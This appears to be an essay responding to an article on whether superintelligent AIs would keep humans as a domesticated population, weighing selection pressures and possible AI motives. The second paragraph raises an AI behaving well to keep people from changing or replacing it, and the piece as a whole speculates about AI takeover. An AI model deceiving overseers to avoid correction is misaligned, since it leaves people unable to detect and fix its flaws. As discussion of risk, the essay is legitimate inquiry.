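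Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* treats AI, rather than humanity, as the domesticated party. It defines domestication as control over reproduction, and points out that people still decide which AI systems to develop and release. Buyers generally want helpful, harmless systems, so selection should favour those traits, much as breeders favoured friendly dogs. A docile superintelligence could then protect people from asteroids and other dangers. This future would not depend on demand for people, because people would be the keepers.

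That conclusion holds only while people control the selection. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher mentioned in the article, argues that competition between companies and armed forces already amounts to natural selection and will favour selfish systems. Breeders can also select only for what they can see. A dog that bites reveals its temperament, but an AI might behave well to keep people from changing or replacing it. People also resemble breeders less as they hand more of the design of new systems over to AI.

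Even the hopeful arguments give little reason to expect a kept population of 100 billion. Farmers keep billions of chickens because each additional bird is more meat to sell, and it is hard to think of a similar reason for a superintelligence to want each additional human. Curiosity or a wish to preserve the species might be satisfied with a few thousand people. An AI that cared about the people already alive might look after all 8 billion of them, but it would not have to create more.

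An AI that wanted as much happiness as possible would have a reason to create enormous numbers of happy beings, but it probably would not choose humans. Smaller creatures, or contented AIs if they can feel anything, might produce more happiness from the same resources, just as someone who wanted to create happy animals would do better to breed mice than cattle. An AI would keep 100 billion people only if it wanted humans in particular, and a great many of them. Stock comes closest to describing a motive for this, but that motive would last only until the robots are ready.
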